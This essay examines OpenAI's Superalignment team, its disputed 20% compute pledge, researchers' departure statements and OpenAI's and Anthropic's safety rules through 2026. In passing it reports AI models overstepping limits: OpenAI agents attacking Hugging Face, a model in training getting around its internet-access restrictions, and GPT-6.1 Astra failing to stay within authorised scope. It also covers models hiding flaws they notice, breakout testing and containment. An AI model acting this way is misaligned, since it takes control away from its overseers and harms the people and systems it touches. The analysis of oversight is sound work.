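Salib, who argued from the departures that OpenAI had abandoned safety, also addressed the suspicion that talk of extinction is advertising. He wrote that companies don't normally tell customers a product might kill them and their families, and that tobacco and opioid makers did the opposite. That answer is less convincing for AI than for cigarettes, because calling a system dangerously powerful also means claiming that it's powerful. CNN notes that AI executives have a financial incentive to exaggerate what their products can do.

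There is little reason to suspect Coxon of this, though. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he left after four months and employees must stay six before any of their shares vest, that is, become theirs to keep. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was aiming to go public at a value that could approach $2 trillion, so the shares might have been worth a lot. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably kept their shares. Kokotajlo had also risked his equity to speak.

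A resignation is stronger evidence when the researcher gives up a lot to leave, since fewer people will do that merely because they are annoyed or want attention. Suppose the sacrifice cuts the invented chances of a resignation from 60% to 40% if there was a failure, and from 30% to 10% if there was not. One such resignation then raises the probability of failure to 80%, as much as two that required little sacrifice. A large sacrifice is good evidence that the researcher is sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right, because a sincere person can still be wrong about the company.

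Specialists can also see things that outsiders can't, although they don't see everything. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" inside the company that it was never clear which promises OpenAI had made, whether it had kept them, or who was responsible for the work. Leike, who ran a team and dealt with the leadership, was better placed to know. He was about the best witness available on whether his own team was getting enough chips.

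The objection that only leavers complain became much weaker in 2026. That July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, according to Nolan. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing senior researchers who led protests at companies where they still worked. Leike did not have public support on that scale from colleagues still at the company in May 2024.

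### Five questions about a departure statement

These considerations reduce to a few questions a reader can ask about any such statement. The table applies them to Leike's thread and Coxon's post.

| Question | Leike, May 2024 | Coxon, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What exactly is the claim? | OpenAI put products ahead of safety, and his team was sometimes short of compute | OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build something that their own staff think could kill everyone |
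| What could the speaker observe? | The leadership's priorities and his team's resources | Pretraining research, and what colleagues said in private; at Anthropic, for only four months |
| What did speaking cost? | A senior job, though he had a similar one at Anthropic within two weeks | His Anthropic shares, two months before they vested |
| Who gains? | Anthropic, a competitor that hired him | Campaigners for a slowdown |
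| Has anyone else confirmed it? | Campbell agreed about priorities, and news reports supported the complaint about compute | Serving Anthropic staff confirmed the fears, but nobody has confirmed a specific lapse |

Coxon's account is weakest on detail. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that he named no project to shut down, no leader who should go and no occasion when executives ignored a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected it to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, because he revealed nothing about either company's practices that wasn't already public. But Forlini admired him for giving up the shares and thought a post without much detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

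These critics are right that the post gives a regulator little to act on. But documents wouldn't settle Coxon's main charge, that racing at all is irresponsible, because that charge is a moral judgement about facts that Anthropic's own people concede. paddo reports that colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct about what staff believe, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

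Hubinger's reply is arguably stronger evidence than the post he replied to. He wrote that the company still lacks a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on course to find one. Coxon trained models, whereas Hubinger was responsible for the alignment work, was still employed there, and had no obvious reason to make his own team look bad. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he added that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that his worry is superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

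Lambert would say that Hubinger and Marks belong to the same culture as Coxon, so their agreement about the danger is weaker evidence than it seems. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He has a point about the shared culture, but the fear isn't limited to two companies. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The objection also applies less to Hubinger's remark about the missing plan, because he would know whether his own company had one.

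Leike's thread, like Coxon's, has no figures or examples, but it concerns one company and matters he dealt with every day. He had less to lose than Coxon and a competitor gained from his move, which is a reason to look for confirmation. However, he didn't recommend Anthropic in the thread, and he blamed OpenAI for things he knew about first-hand. The thread is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI neglected the work, but very weak evidence that the methods were failing, which he never claimed. His complaint about compute, unlike Coxon's main charge, can also be checked against OpenAI's records.

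## Did the team get the computing power it was promised?

Leike complained that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI had put a number on what the work was supposed to get, but the complaint is hard to check against that number because OpenAI has published no account of what it delivered and never explained exactly what it had promised.

### The wording of the pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. A summary at the top of the announcement doesn't mention the four years. Neither version makes clear whether the team would have continuous use of the 20% or a fixed total to use up.

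Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 within a year.

| How to read the pledge | What alignment work gets | Share of the tripled fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the 2023 fleet, kept running for four years | 20 units at any time | 6.7% |
| One year's use of those 20 units, spread over four years | 5 units at any time, on average | 1.7% |
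| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at any time | 20 units at first, 60 once the fleet has tripled | 20% |

After a year, the most generous reading gives alignment work twelve times as much as the least generous one.

The words "to date" tie the promise to July 2023, so the text gives little support for reading it as a share of all the computing power OpenAI would ever have. Many people still understood it that way. The host of 80,000 Hours introduced the project as receiving over 20% of OpenAI's computational resources, and Quartz later described the pledge as 20% of the company's computing power over four years. Leike himself left out "to date" when he tweeted, "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

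### What Leike said it meant

Leike and Sutskever were the announcement's two named authors, so Leike's explanation carries some weight. He told Filan that "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. He repeated this on 80,000 Hours after the host mentioned some people's concern that a fixed amount might become a small share of a growing computing fleet. Leike didn't dispute this, but he thought people should compare the pledge with OpenAI's previous spending on alignment, and said it was much more than a threefold increase.

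Leike's pledge was 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023, including compute on order. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the same proportion as new compute arrived, Leike said that depended on how things went. He said the work might need much less than 20%, or so much more that the team would have to ask for more. He didn't say whether the 20% was a constant supply or a fixed total, though he talked about spending it wisely, which fits a total slightly better.

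Counting the orders makes a large difference. In the invented example, suppose OpenAI had already ordered half of the 200 extra units by July 2023. The pledge would then apply to 200 units instead of 100, so the team would get 40 units running constantly, or 10 if OpenAI spread the total over four years. If OpenAI had ordered all 200, the figures would be 60 and 15. A constant supply on Leike's terms could therefore be as much as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, at least for the first year.

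He also told 80,000 Hours that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his researchers might develop a method, and a team better at running things at scale might then use most of the chips.

Leike told Filan that OpenAI chose 20% because it wanted a number large enough to show it was serious. With a much larger number, people could have asked whether OpenAI could still train leading models. Leike thought the pledge might exceed all other investment in alignment combined.

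### What Fortune and The New Yorker reported

Four days after Leike's thread, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never kept the pledge, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team received far less compute than promised, through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

Researchers at OpenAI could also ask between budget meetings for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute. The sources said executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Murati, helped make the decisions.

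One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. But all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023.

They disagreed about when the shortage began. Five backed Leike's account and said the team's access to computing power got worse after the board removed Altman and he returned in November 2023. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Both accounts could be true if an existing shortage got worse.

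The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity, or both, so readers can't tell which of them had a grievance. But Kahn named the executives involved and described the procedure, details that OpenAI could deny if they were wrong. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to him. Quartz didn't get an immediate response from OpenAI either, and its article repeats Kahn's findings without independently confirming them.

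Almost two years later, in April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). According to Tech Brew's summary, they reported that the team got only around 1% to 2%, apparently of the company's computing power, "on the oldest hardware".

The hardware matters because newer AI chips do much more work per hour than older ones. If the 1% to 2% is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power was even smaller.

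The investigation drew on memos Sutskever compiled and notes Amodei took while at OpenAI. Amodei left years before the Superalignment team existed, so the figure can't have come from his notes, and Tech Brew doesn't say who supplied it. The two reports agree, but they may not be independent, because some of Kahn's sources may also have talked to The New Yorker.

Tech Brew quotes two remarks that OpenAI's side made to The New Yorker, and neither addresses the figure. Altman said the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply was odd because OpenAI's alignment researchers had their own public blog.

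Press coverage of the trial of Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026 mentions no documents or sworn testimony about the pledge. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) quotes the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Campbell's reported testimony covers the team's purpose and closure but not its share of computing power.

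The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Randall Jackson, one of OpenAI's lawyers, asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, whether OpenAI lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission. Schizer didn't name any part, but replied that OpenAI could have had more money if the board had done its job. Jackson based his argument on the current value of the non-profit's stake in the company, which doesn't show how many chips OpenAI could spare in 2023.

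### Was the promise broken?

If OpenAI promised to keep a fifth of its 2023 fleet running for alignment, it clearly broke the promise. Kahn's sources directly ruled out that it kept that much running. In the invented example, the team should have had 6.7% of the tripled fleet, and 1% to 2% is less than a third of that.

Whether the team got its share is less clear if the 20% was a total for the whole four years. Spread evenly, that comes to 1.7% of the tripled fleet, which is within The New Yorker's range, so a defender of OpenAI could say the team was getting roughly its due. But even at 2%, the team would not have had its 5 units until the fleet had grown to 250, which with steady growth would have happened in the ninth of the team's ten months. And if OpenAI had half of its new chips on order in July 2023, the team was due 3.3% of the tripled fleet, well above what it reportedly got.

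OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of the total at the end. In the example, that might mean 1 or 2 units a year for three years and then 14 to 17 in the fourth. Nobody could then say before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. But such a plan would have helped Leike's team very little in its first year, and it's hard to reconcile with his claim that the size of the pledge showed how serious OpenAI was.

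OpenAI's best defence is probably that it promised the computing power for work on alignment, not specifically to the Superalignment team. Both reports count only what that team got and leave out alignment work elsewhere in the company. I doubt that including this work would make up the shortfall, because Leike said on 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the researchers had nothing ready to run at scale, so other teams would have had little to scale up. If those teams had still used a lot of compute on the problem, OpenAI could have said so when Fortune asked, although companies do keep such figures secret for commercial reasons.

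The refused requests for chips are more damaging than the percentage, because they don't depend on how the 20% is calculated. Leike had said publicly that he was pretty confident his team could get more than 20% if it had a good plan for using it. According to Kahn's sources, the team was far below 20% and still couldn't get extra chips for new projects. Even if OpenAI kept to some literal reading of its pledge, it wasn't treating alignment the way Leike had led people to expect.

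### What the shortage says about the research

Managers sometimes refuse requests for chips because they think the research is weak, and if that happened here, the refusals would be some evidence against the team's approach. Nobody has published the requests, so outsiders can't judge them, but the timing suggests another explanation. Most of Kahn's sources said access got worse after November 2023, even though the team published its best-known results that December. Sutskever had just tried to remove the chief executive, which clearly changed the team's standing. One source's account that the team had been short of computing power from the start fits this explanation less well.

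It's also unclear how much the missing chips would have helped. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had stymied the team's more ambitious ideas, but the article doesn't describe them. Judging by Leike's interviews, one may have been automated interpretability, in which one AI model explains the inner workings of another. OpenAI's researchers had already asked GPT-4 to explain every neuron (a small computing element) in GPT-2, and doing the same for a leading model would take far more compute. But Leike told Filan that the explanations generally weren't very good and that the method wasn't quite the right one yet, so more chips would mostly have produced more poor explanations.

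The largest use of compute was supposed to be the automated alignment researcher. Leike planned to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align it and to have mostly finished it by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it to align superintelligence. The team had tried to get GPT-4 to do alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough. So the team would have needed the most compute in its third and fourth years, once better models existed, but OpenAI dissolved it in the first year.

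The broken promise is therefore poor evidence that the approach was failing. The team's weak result on predicting which answers people prefer is much better evidence of difficulty, because the researchers did get to run that experiment. OpenAI never gave the rest of the programme a full trial. Even if the team had received every promised chip in its first year, most of the plan would still have had to wait for a more capable model.

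Leike told Filan that the team's main bet was to turn compute into alignment, and that the 20% showed the bet "is supported by OpenAI". Besides technical success, the plan required OpenAI to keep giving scarce chips to work that no product depended on. If Kahn's sources are right, the company was refusing them within months. Leike's new team at Anthropic depends on the same kind of support from Anthropic's management.

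## What OpenAI's own criteria could have registered

By May 2024 OpenAI had published several statements of what success, failure or danger would look like, but none obliged it to say so if its effort to align superintelligence was in trouble. Its most detailed rules covered what models could do, and its plan for alignment research set an end goal with no agreed tests along the way. OpenAI could therefore lose both leaders of the Superalignment team, refuse the team's requests for chips and close it without triggering a review or a pause under its own published rules.

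### The footnote and the deadline

OpenAI defined success in a footnote to its July 2023 announcement. Solving the problem would include providing "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". If the team couldn't reach a very high level of confidence in its solutions, OpenAI wrote, "we hope our findings let us and the community plan appropriately".

The standard is demanding, and it leaves the decision to people who have less reason than OpenAI to fool themselves. But OpenAI didn't name these people or explain how they would reach an answer. Planning appropriately could mean slowing down, changing the research or handing it to someone else, and OpenAI said only that it hoped such planning would be possible.

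The criterion in the footnote also couldn't distinguish a failing project from an unfinished one. In May 2024 the field had not accepted any solution, but that would have been true even if the team had done brilliant work for ten months, and it had been true on the day OpenAI announced the team. The lack of an accepted solution was therefore not evidence that the project was failing.

Only the four-year goal put a time limit on this. Leike told Filan that it meant mid-2027, more than three years after OpenAI closed the team. He also made the date depend on how fast models improved. If they weren't good enough to do alignment research by then, he said, the project "might take longer, but for the best reasons", since the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence seemed likely to arrive early, the team would have to change its plan.

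That is sensible, but it means a missed deadline wouldn't clearly count as a failure even in mid-2027. Somebody would have to decide whether the models or the alignment research had fallen behind, and the team that could have explained the delay no longer exists.

### What Leike said would count as progress

In the announcement OpenAI claimed to have "increasingly useful metrics for progress", but gave no values that the team had to reach. Leike was more specific in interviews. One of his measures was the discriminator-critique gap, which is meant to catch a model that has noticed a flaw in a piece of work and doesn't mention it. Researchers measure it like this:

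1. They take a piece of work, such as a program, and make a second version with a subtle flaw in it.
2. They train a copy of the model to tell the two versions apart. This copy is the discriminator, and its accuracy shows how much the model is able to notice.
3. They ask another copy to write a critique of the flawed version, and count how often it mentions the flaw.
4. They compare the two rates.

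Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discriminator recognises 90 flawed programs out of 100 while the critiques mention the flaw in only 60. In 30 cases the model had information that a human reviewer wouldn't have got. Leike told Filan that a large gap would be "very worrying" and a small one "somewhat reassuring". The method's great advantage is that it works on tasks where no expert knows the right answer. Filan doubted that it fully escapes the old problem, because a discriminator might learn to spot what looks wrong to people rather than what is wrong.

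Leike mentioned other signs of progress. He told 80,000 Hours that in an earlier randomised trial, people who saw model-written critiques found 50% more flaws in summaries. For interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, he wanted researchers to learn something new about a reward model as large as GPT-4. His most practical test was whether the team's methods would help to align GPT-5, which he described to Filan as the team's feedback signal from the rest of the company.

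Of the tests described in the interviews, the GPT-5 test comes closest to an interim pass-or-fail test. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about fifteen months after it had closed the team. Leike's other milestones, set for mid-2025 and mid-2026, also fell after the closure. By mid-2025, he wanted the problem broken down far enough that most of the remaining work felt like engineering.

So the plan did have interim goals of a kind. But Leike gave them in reply to an interviewer's question, and OpenAI hadn't included them in its announcement. It is also hard for anyone else to check a researcher's feeling that the rest is engineering.

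One result the team published did look bad. When predicting people's preferences, large models recovered roughly 10% of the performance gap. If OpenAI had promised to rethink the plan when a result fell below some figure, this one might have counted as a failure. But the result was about plain RLHF, and OpenAI had founded the team because it expected RLHF to stop working, so the result supported the case for the project.

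Both interviewers asked what would happen if the team failed. Leike told Filan that "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal", and that OpenAI would then have to ask whether it could get more time or whether its general approach was misguided. He told 80,000 Hours that if models were very powerful by then and alignment methods weren't ready, that would be the time to argue that everyone should "chill out". The leading companies, he said, would have to get together, put more resources into alignment and perhaps slow down.

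His condition was that the researchers first try really hard, so that they could lay out everything they had attempted, with the results, and other people could look at the evidence and agree.

Leike had imagined a negative verdict on the approach as a scientific report at the end of a serious attempt. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI never gave the team the compute it had promised. In May 2024 it closed the team, in the first year of a four-year project. Leike couldn't have written that report then, even if he had believed that the methods were failing. The closure also removed the people whose job would have included announcing the project's failure.

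Leike said the team shouldn't be the final judge of its own success. He told Filan that it wasn't well placed to audit OpenAI because it wasn't independent of the company. Outside experts and auditors would have to be convinced. He told 80,000 Hours that release decisions would rest with OpenAI's safety reviews and ultimately with the non-profit's board, which could block a model whatever the commercial reasons for releasing it.

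A listener asked whether OpenAI could commit to holding back systems above some level of capability until scientists broadly agreed that alignment was solved for them. Leike made no such commitment. He said OpenAI would have to convince scientists anyway, because he didn't think the world would let it build something catastrophically dangerous. A few months later, most of the board members he was relying on had left the board.

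### The safety ratio and the Charter

OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". This standard is different because it concerns the direction of change, so a company could fall short of it at any time, including in May 2024.

Safety research can also speed up and still fail this standard. Suppose that safety research advances by 2 units and capabilities by 4 in one year, and by 3 and 8 in the next. Safety research has sped up, but its ratio to capabilities progress has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.38. Similarly, Leike listed his team's achievements in his thread and still said that the company was on the wrong trajectory.

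But nobody has agreed on units for either kind of progress, and the result depends heavily on which units are used. A count of published papers might have favoured OpenAI in the spring of 2024, while a count of its long-term safety researchers would have gone against it. OpenAI also didn't assign anyone to calculate the ratio. The ratio could have shown the trouble only if someone had first found a way to measure it.

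In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a late race to AGI that left no time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

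The trigger depends on another developer's progress toward AGI, so OpenAI could close all its safety teams without meeting the condition. Leike's move to Anthropic might have been some evidence about which company took safety more seriously. But OpenAI, with its own business at stake, would also have had to decide that a competitor shared its values and was within about two years of AGI.

The Charter also commits OpenAI to "doing the research required to make AGI safe". This commitment is more relevant to May 2024, when the company closed the team it had set up for such research. But OpenAI decides what research is required, and it said the work was continuing elsewhere.

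It's no longer clear how much of the Charter applies. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of commitments on 26 April. Euronews (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, but the Charter was still on the company's website in June with its promise to do so. According to The Decoder, one of the new principles, adaptability, explicitly reserves OpenAI's right to change course.

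The Charter's remedy for the race was for one competitor to drop out, but Altman had by then proposed another. He wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring.

### The Preparedness Framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the closest thing the company had to rules with consequences. OpenAI would test its most capable models for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. It would rate each danger low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards.

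OpenAI could release a model only if its ratings after safeguards were medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if they were high or lower. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence, the company's leadership made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Sutskever's and Leike's departures became public. In a safety report that August, it rated the model medium for persuasion and low for everything else. Medium was the highest rating OpenAI's rules allowed for release. The rating did not take into account the loss of people working on future models.

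A company with no alignment researchers could get the same ratings, as long as its models weren't yet good enough at dangerous tasks. Alignment came into the framework mainly at the critical level, where OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that a model wouldn't start such tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. The Superalignment team was the obvious group to work out how to get that evidence, so the framework relied on the team's research for its hardest case. But OpenAI had no rule for checking that the research was on course.

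OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, but it still applied to one model at a time. The revision reduced the levels to high and critical, and the categories to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Models at the high level would require strong safeguards before release, and those at the critical level would require them during development as well. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

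OpenAI began another rewrite of its safety rules in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI acted after that attack and after its new model, Astra, had neared the critical level for cyberattacks. She put the extra computing power needed for its new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI had promised the same percentage for superalignment, but the monitoring is for models that already exist.

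Axios reported that on 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as critical for cyberattacks, and two days later the company began releasing it to selected customers with its cyber abilities restricted. Even reaching the highest threshold therefore led to safeguards and a limited release.

### The criteria side by side

| Criterion | What OpenAI would measure | Who would judge | Did the events of May 2024 fall under it? |
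| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Footnote to the Superalignment announcement, July 2023 | Whether evidence convinces the field that the problem is solved | The machine learning and safety community, with no named body | No, because nobody had claimed a solution |
| Four-year goal | Whether the core technical problems are solved by mid-2027 | Not stated, though Leike promised to tell the public | No, the deadline was three years away |
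| Leike's interim marks, 2023 interviews | Whether suitable techniques exist by mid-2025 and the automated researcher is mostly finished by mid-2026 | The team itself | No, the earliest was a year away |
| Leike's measures of progress | Hidden flaws that a model reports, help with aligning GPT-5 | The team and its colleagues | No, OpenAI had set no required values |
| Ratio of safety to capability progress, February 2023 | Whether safety is gaining on capability | Not stated | Arguably, but nobody had defined the units |
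| Charter promise to stop competing, 2018 | How close another careful project is to AGI | OpenAI | No, the trigger is a competitor's progress |
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | A model's dangerous abilities, before and after safeguards | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership, with the board able to reverse | No, a change of staff doesn't affect a model's score |

The table omits the promise of compute because the promise was a commitment of resources, not a test of results. It was the only thing OpenAI had published that clearly applied to the refused requests for chips, but breaking it had no consequence.

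OpenAI could fairly answer that companies don't normally publish rules about who leads a team or when to merge one. It also responded by setting up its Safety and Security Committee eleven days after Leike's thread. However, no published criterion had called for a committee, and OpenAI asked it to review the company's safeguards, not to decide whether the July 2023 plan was still in effect.

Rules can cover this kind of event even if no one knows how to measure alignment. In the United States, a listed company must report its auditor's resignation within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements with the auditor over roughly the previous two years. The resignation doesn't prove fraud, but investors learn of it and both sides have to explain it. OpenAI could have promised something similar for the leaders of its alignment work, or a yearly statement of the compute they received.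 Under such rules, Leike's long disagreement with the leadership would have been disclosed routinely.

### Negative verdicts in 2026

Two years later, OpenAI's own checks did lead it to halt work on its models. On 18 August 2026, a month after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company said it had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September a model in training got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI halted other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools.

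The third decision came closest to a verdict on alignment. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Acting without permission is the kind of failure that alignment research exists to prevent, whereas a capability test shows what a model could do if asked.

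It was also the kind of case Leike considered easy in 2023, when he told Filan that a system everyone agrees is misaligned won't get released. He was more afraid of a system that is probably fine but still worries a few experts, while every week of delay costs the company a fortune and every further test is inconclusive. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra apparently had a clear result, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with an unclear one.

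OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the system the company had built by November. A model moves from research to employee use to public release, and needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and says that this slows its releases. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. This is far more than OpenAI had published in May 2024, though the people who judge safety still work for the company or sit on its board.

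In the same post, OpenAI wrote that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", a judgement about the state of alignment in general. It is therefore containing its models more tightly while alignment research catches up. It trains its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to test whether the barriers hold.

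OpenAI sometimes reports shortfalls that have no automatic consequence. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around values such as faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported the company's admission that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document. The Model Spec is a training target, and OpenAI can keep selling a model that falls short of it.

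### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026, the day Reuters reported the shelving, OpenAI proposed a stricter approach to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

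Under a threshold rule, training continues if tests on a half-trained model are inconclusive, because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Requiring a safety case would shift the burden of proof to the developer, so the same results would stop training. Leike's worrying scenario of endless inconclusive tests would then lead to a halt by default.

Such a rule would also make a company's schedule depend on alignment research. A company that neglected the research would eventually have no evidence to put in the document, and its next training run couldn't continue. If the rule had applied to OpenAI in 2024, executives would have had a practical reason to give the Superalignment team its chips, even though no product at the time needed the results.

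OpenAI doesn't claim to have got this far. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and admits that making them as rigorous as they are in aviation will be hard because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigating incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI would also write the safety case itself, and a developer in a hurry might accept a weak one. The proposal would work much better if someone outside the company had the power to reject the case.

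### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had adopted something like this link between research and training in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set security and safety measures for each. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models reached a level before that level's measures were ready.

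This is a rule about models, as OpenAI's framework was. But Anthropic acknowledged that the higher levels might require methods that didn't exist yet, such as using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. If that research failed, the company would eventually have to stop. A pledge like this can make a failure of alignment research visible, but only after a sufficiently dangerous model has arrived.

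Anthropic weakened the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic replaced the old structure with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Its reasoning follows the race argument, as does OpenAI's 2025 clause about less careful competitors.

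The pledge was meant for times when a competitor is close behind, because a company is then under the greatest pressure to skip a safeguard. The change does the most harm in that situation, since Anthropic is now free to carry on. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least have pointed to a broken promise.

Yet later that year, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), Anthropic did delay the pretraining of its new leading models by six weeks, and it said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incidents. OpenAI paused in August and September, though it had never made a general pledge like Anthropic's. So in 2026 both companies did more than their rules required. They deserve credit for that, but the public can't rely on executives to make such decisions when they are free not to.

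### One model or the whole approach

Each of OpenAI's 2026 decisions concerned particular models or training runs and had an obvious remedy, such as a tighter sandbox, better monitoring or more time. A verdict on the whole approach might instead be that using AI systems to align more capable ones isn't working, or that safety methods are falling behind faster than anyone can repair them.

Judgments about individual models don't necessarily show whether the overall approach works. If OpenAI held back three models in a row because each exceeded its authority, then fixed and released each one, the process would have worked three times under the company's rules. Robinson would say that the same fault had recurred in stronger models, and that the fourth time it might be impossible to undo. Both descriptions would fit the facts, and OpenAI hasn't said how many repeated failures would make it doubt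 the approach.

It's hard to write a good rule for this because research often looks bad before it works, and a fixed target would tempt people to raise the number instead of solving the problem. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he kept wondering whether his team was measuring the right thing, and he called finding a metric that people can safely optimise the core of the alignment problem. A criterion for the whole approach would run into the same difficulty. But OpenAI could still commit to a rough rule, such as halting the next generation of models if unauthorised behaviour on fresh tests hadn't fallen over the previous two.

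The nearest thing so far is a proposal from Altman and Brockman that InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026. They want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would raise the limits as confidence in safety, security and alignment methods grows, and would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed one. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it went far beyond what they can understand, and they think society should decide how far AI systems may go.

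This would tie the permitted level of capability to the state of the science rather than to one model's test results. If alignment research stalled, the limit would stay where it was. But Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

Measurement is a problem too. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of text prediction that Zarkesh considered only a rough guide. Pachocki concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests focusing on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

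Even this proposal might not have detected the dissolution of the Superalignment team in May 2024. A company that closed its long-term alignment team could stay under the existing limit for years, because the methods it already had would still be good enough for the models of the day.

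## Why the verdicts came from people leaving

In May 2024 none of OpenAI's published rules obliged it to judge its own alignment effort, so the public heard the judgement from individuals, most of whom were leaving or had already left. Perhaps only people with a grievance reached harsh conclusions, or perhaps many people did and only those on their way out could risk saying so. Anyone using the leavers' views to infer what their colleagues thought has to decide which explanation is right.

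### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked what people do when an organisation they work for, belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or object and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is simple, and a customer who switches brands needn't explain why, but voice takes effort and only works if somebody in charge listens.

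A complaint has more force when the person making it could leave, but when leaving is easy, the people who would have complained most leave. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The most demanding customers had moved their goods to lorries, so the railway's managers no longer heard their complaints. The managers hardly felt the lost revenue either, because the state covered the railway's losses.

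OpenAI was in a similar position with its safety researchers. They could readily move to Anthropic, and OpenAI's customers didn't leave when they did. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign and the board gave way within days, but the people working on long-term safety were too few to make a comparable threat.

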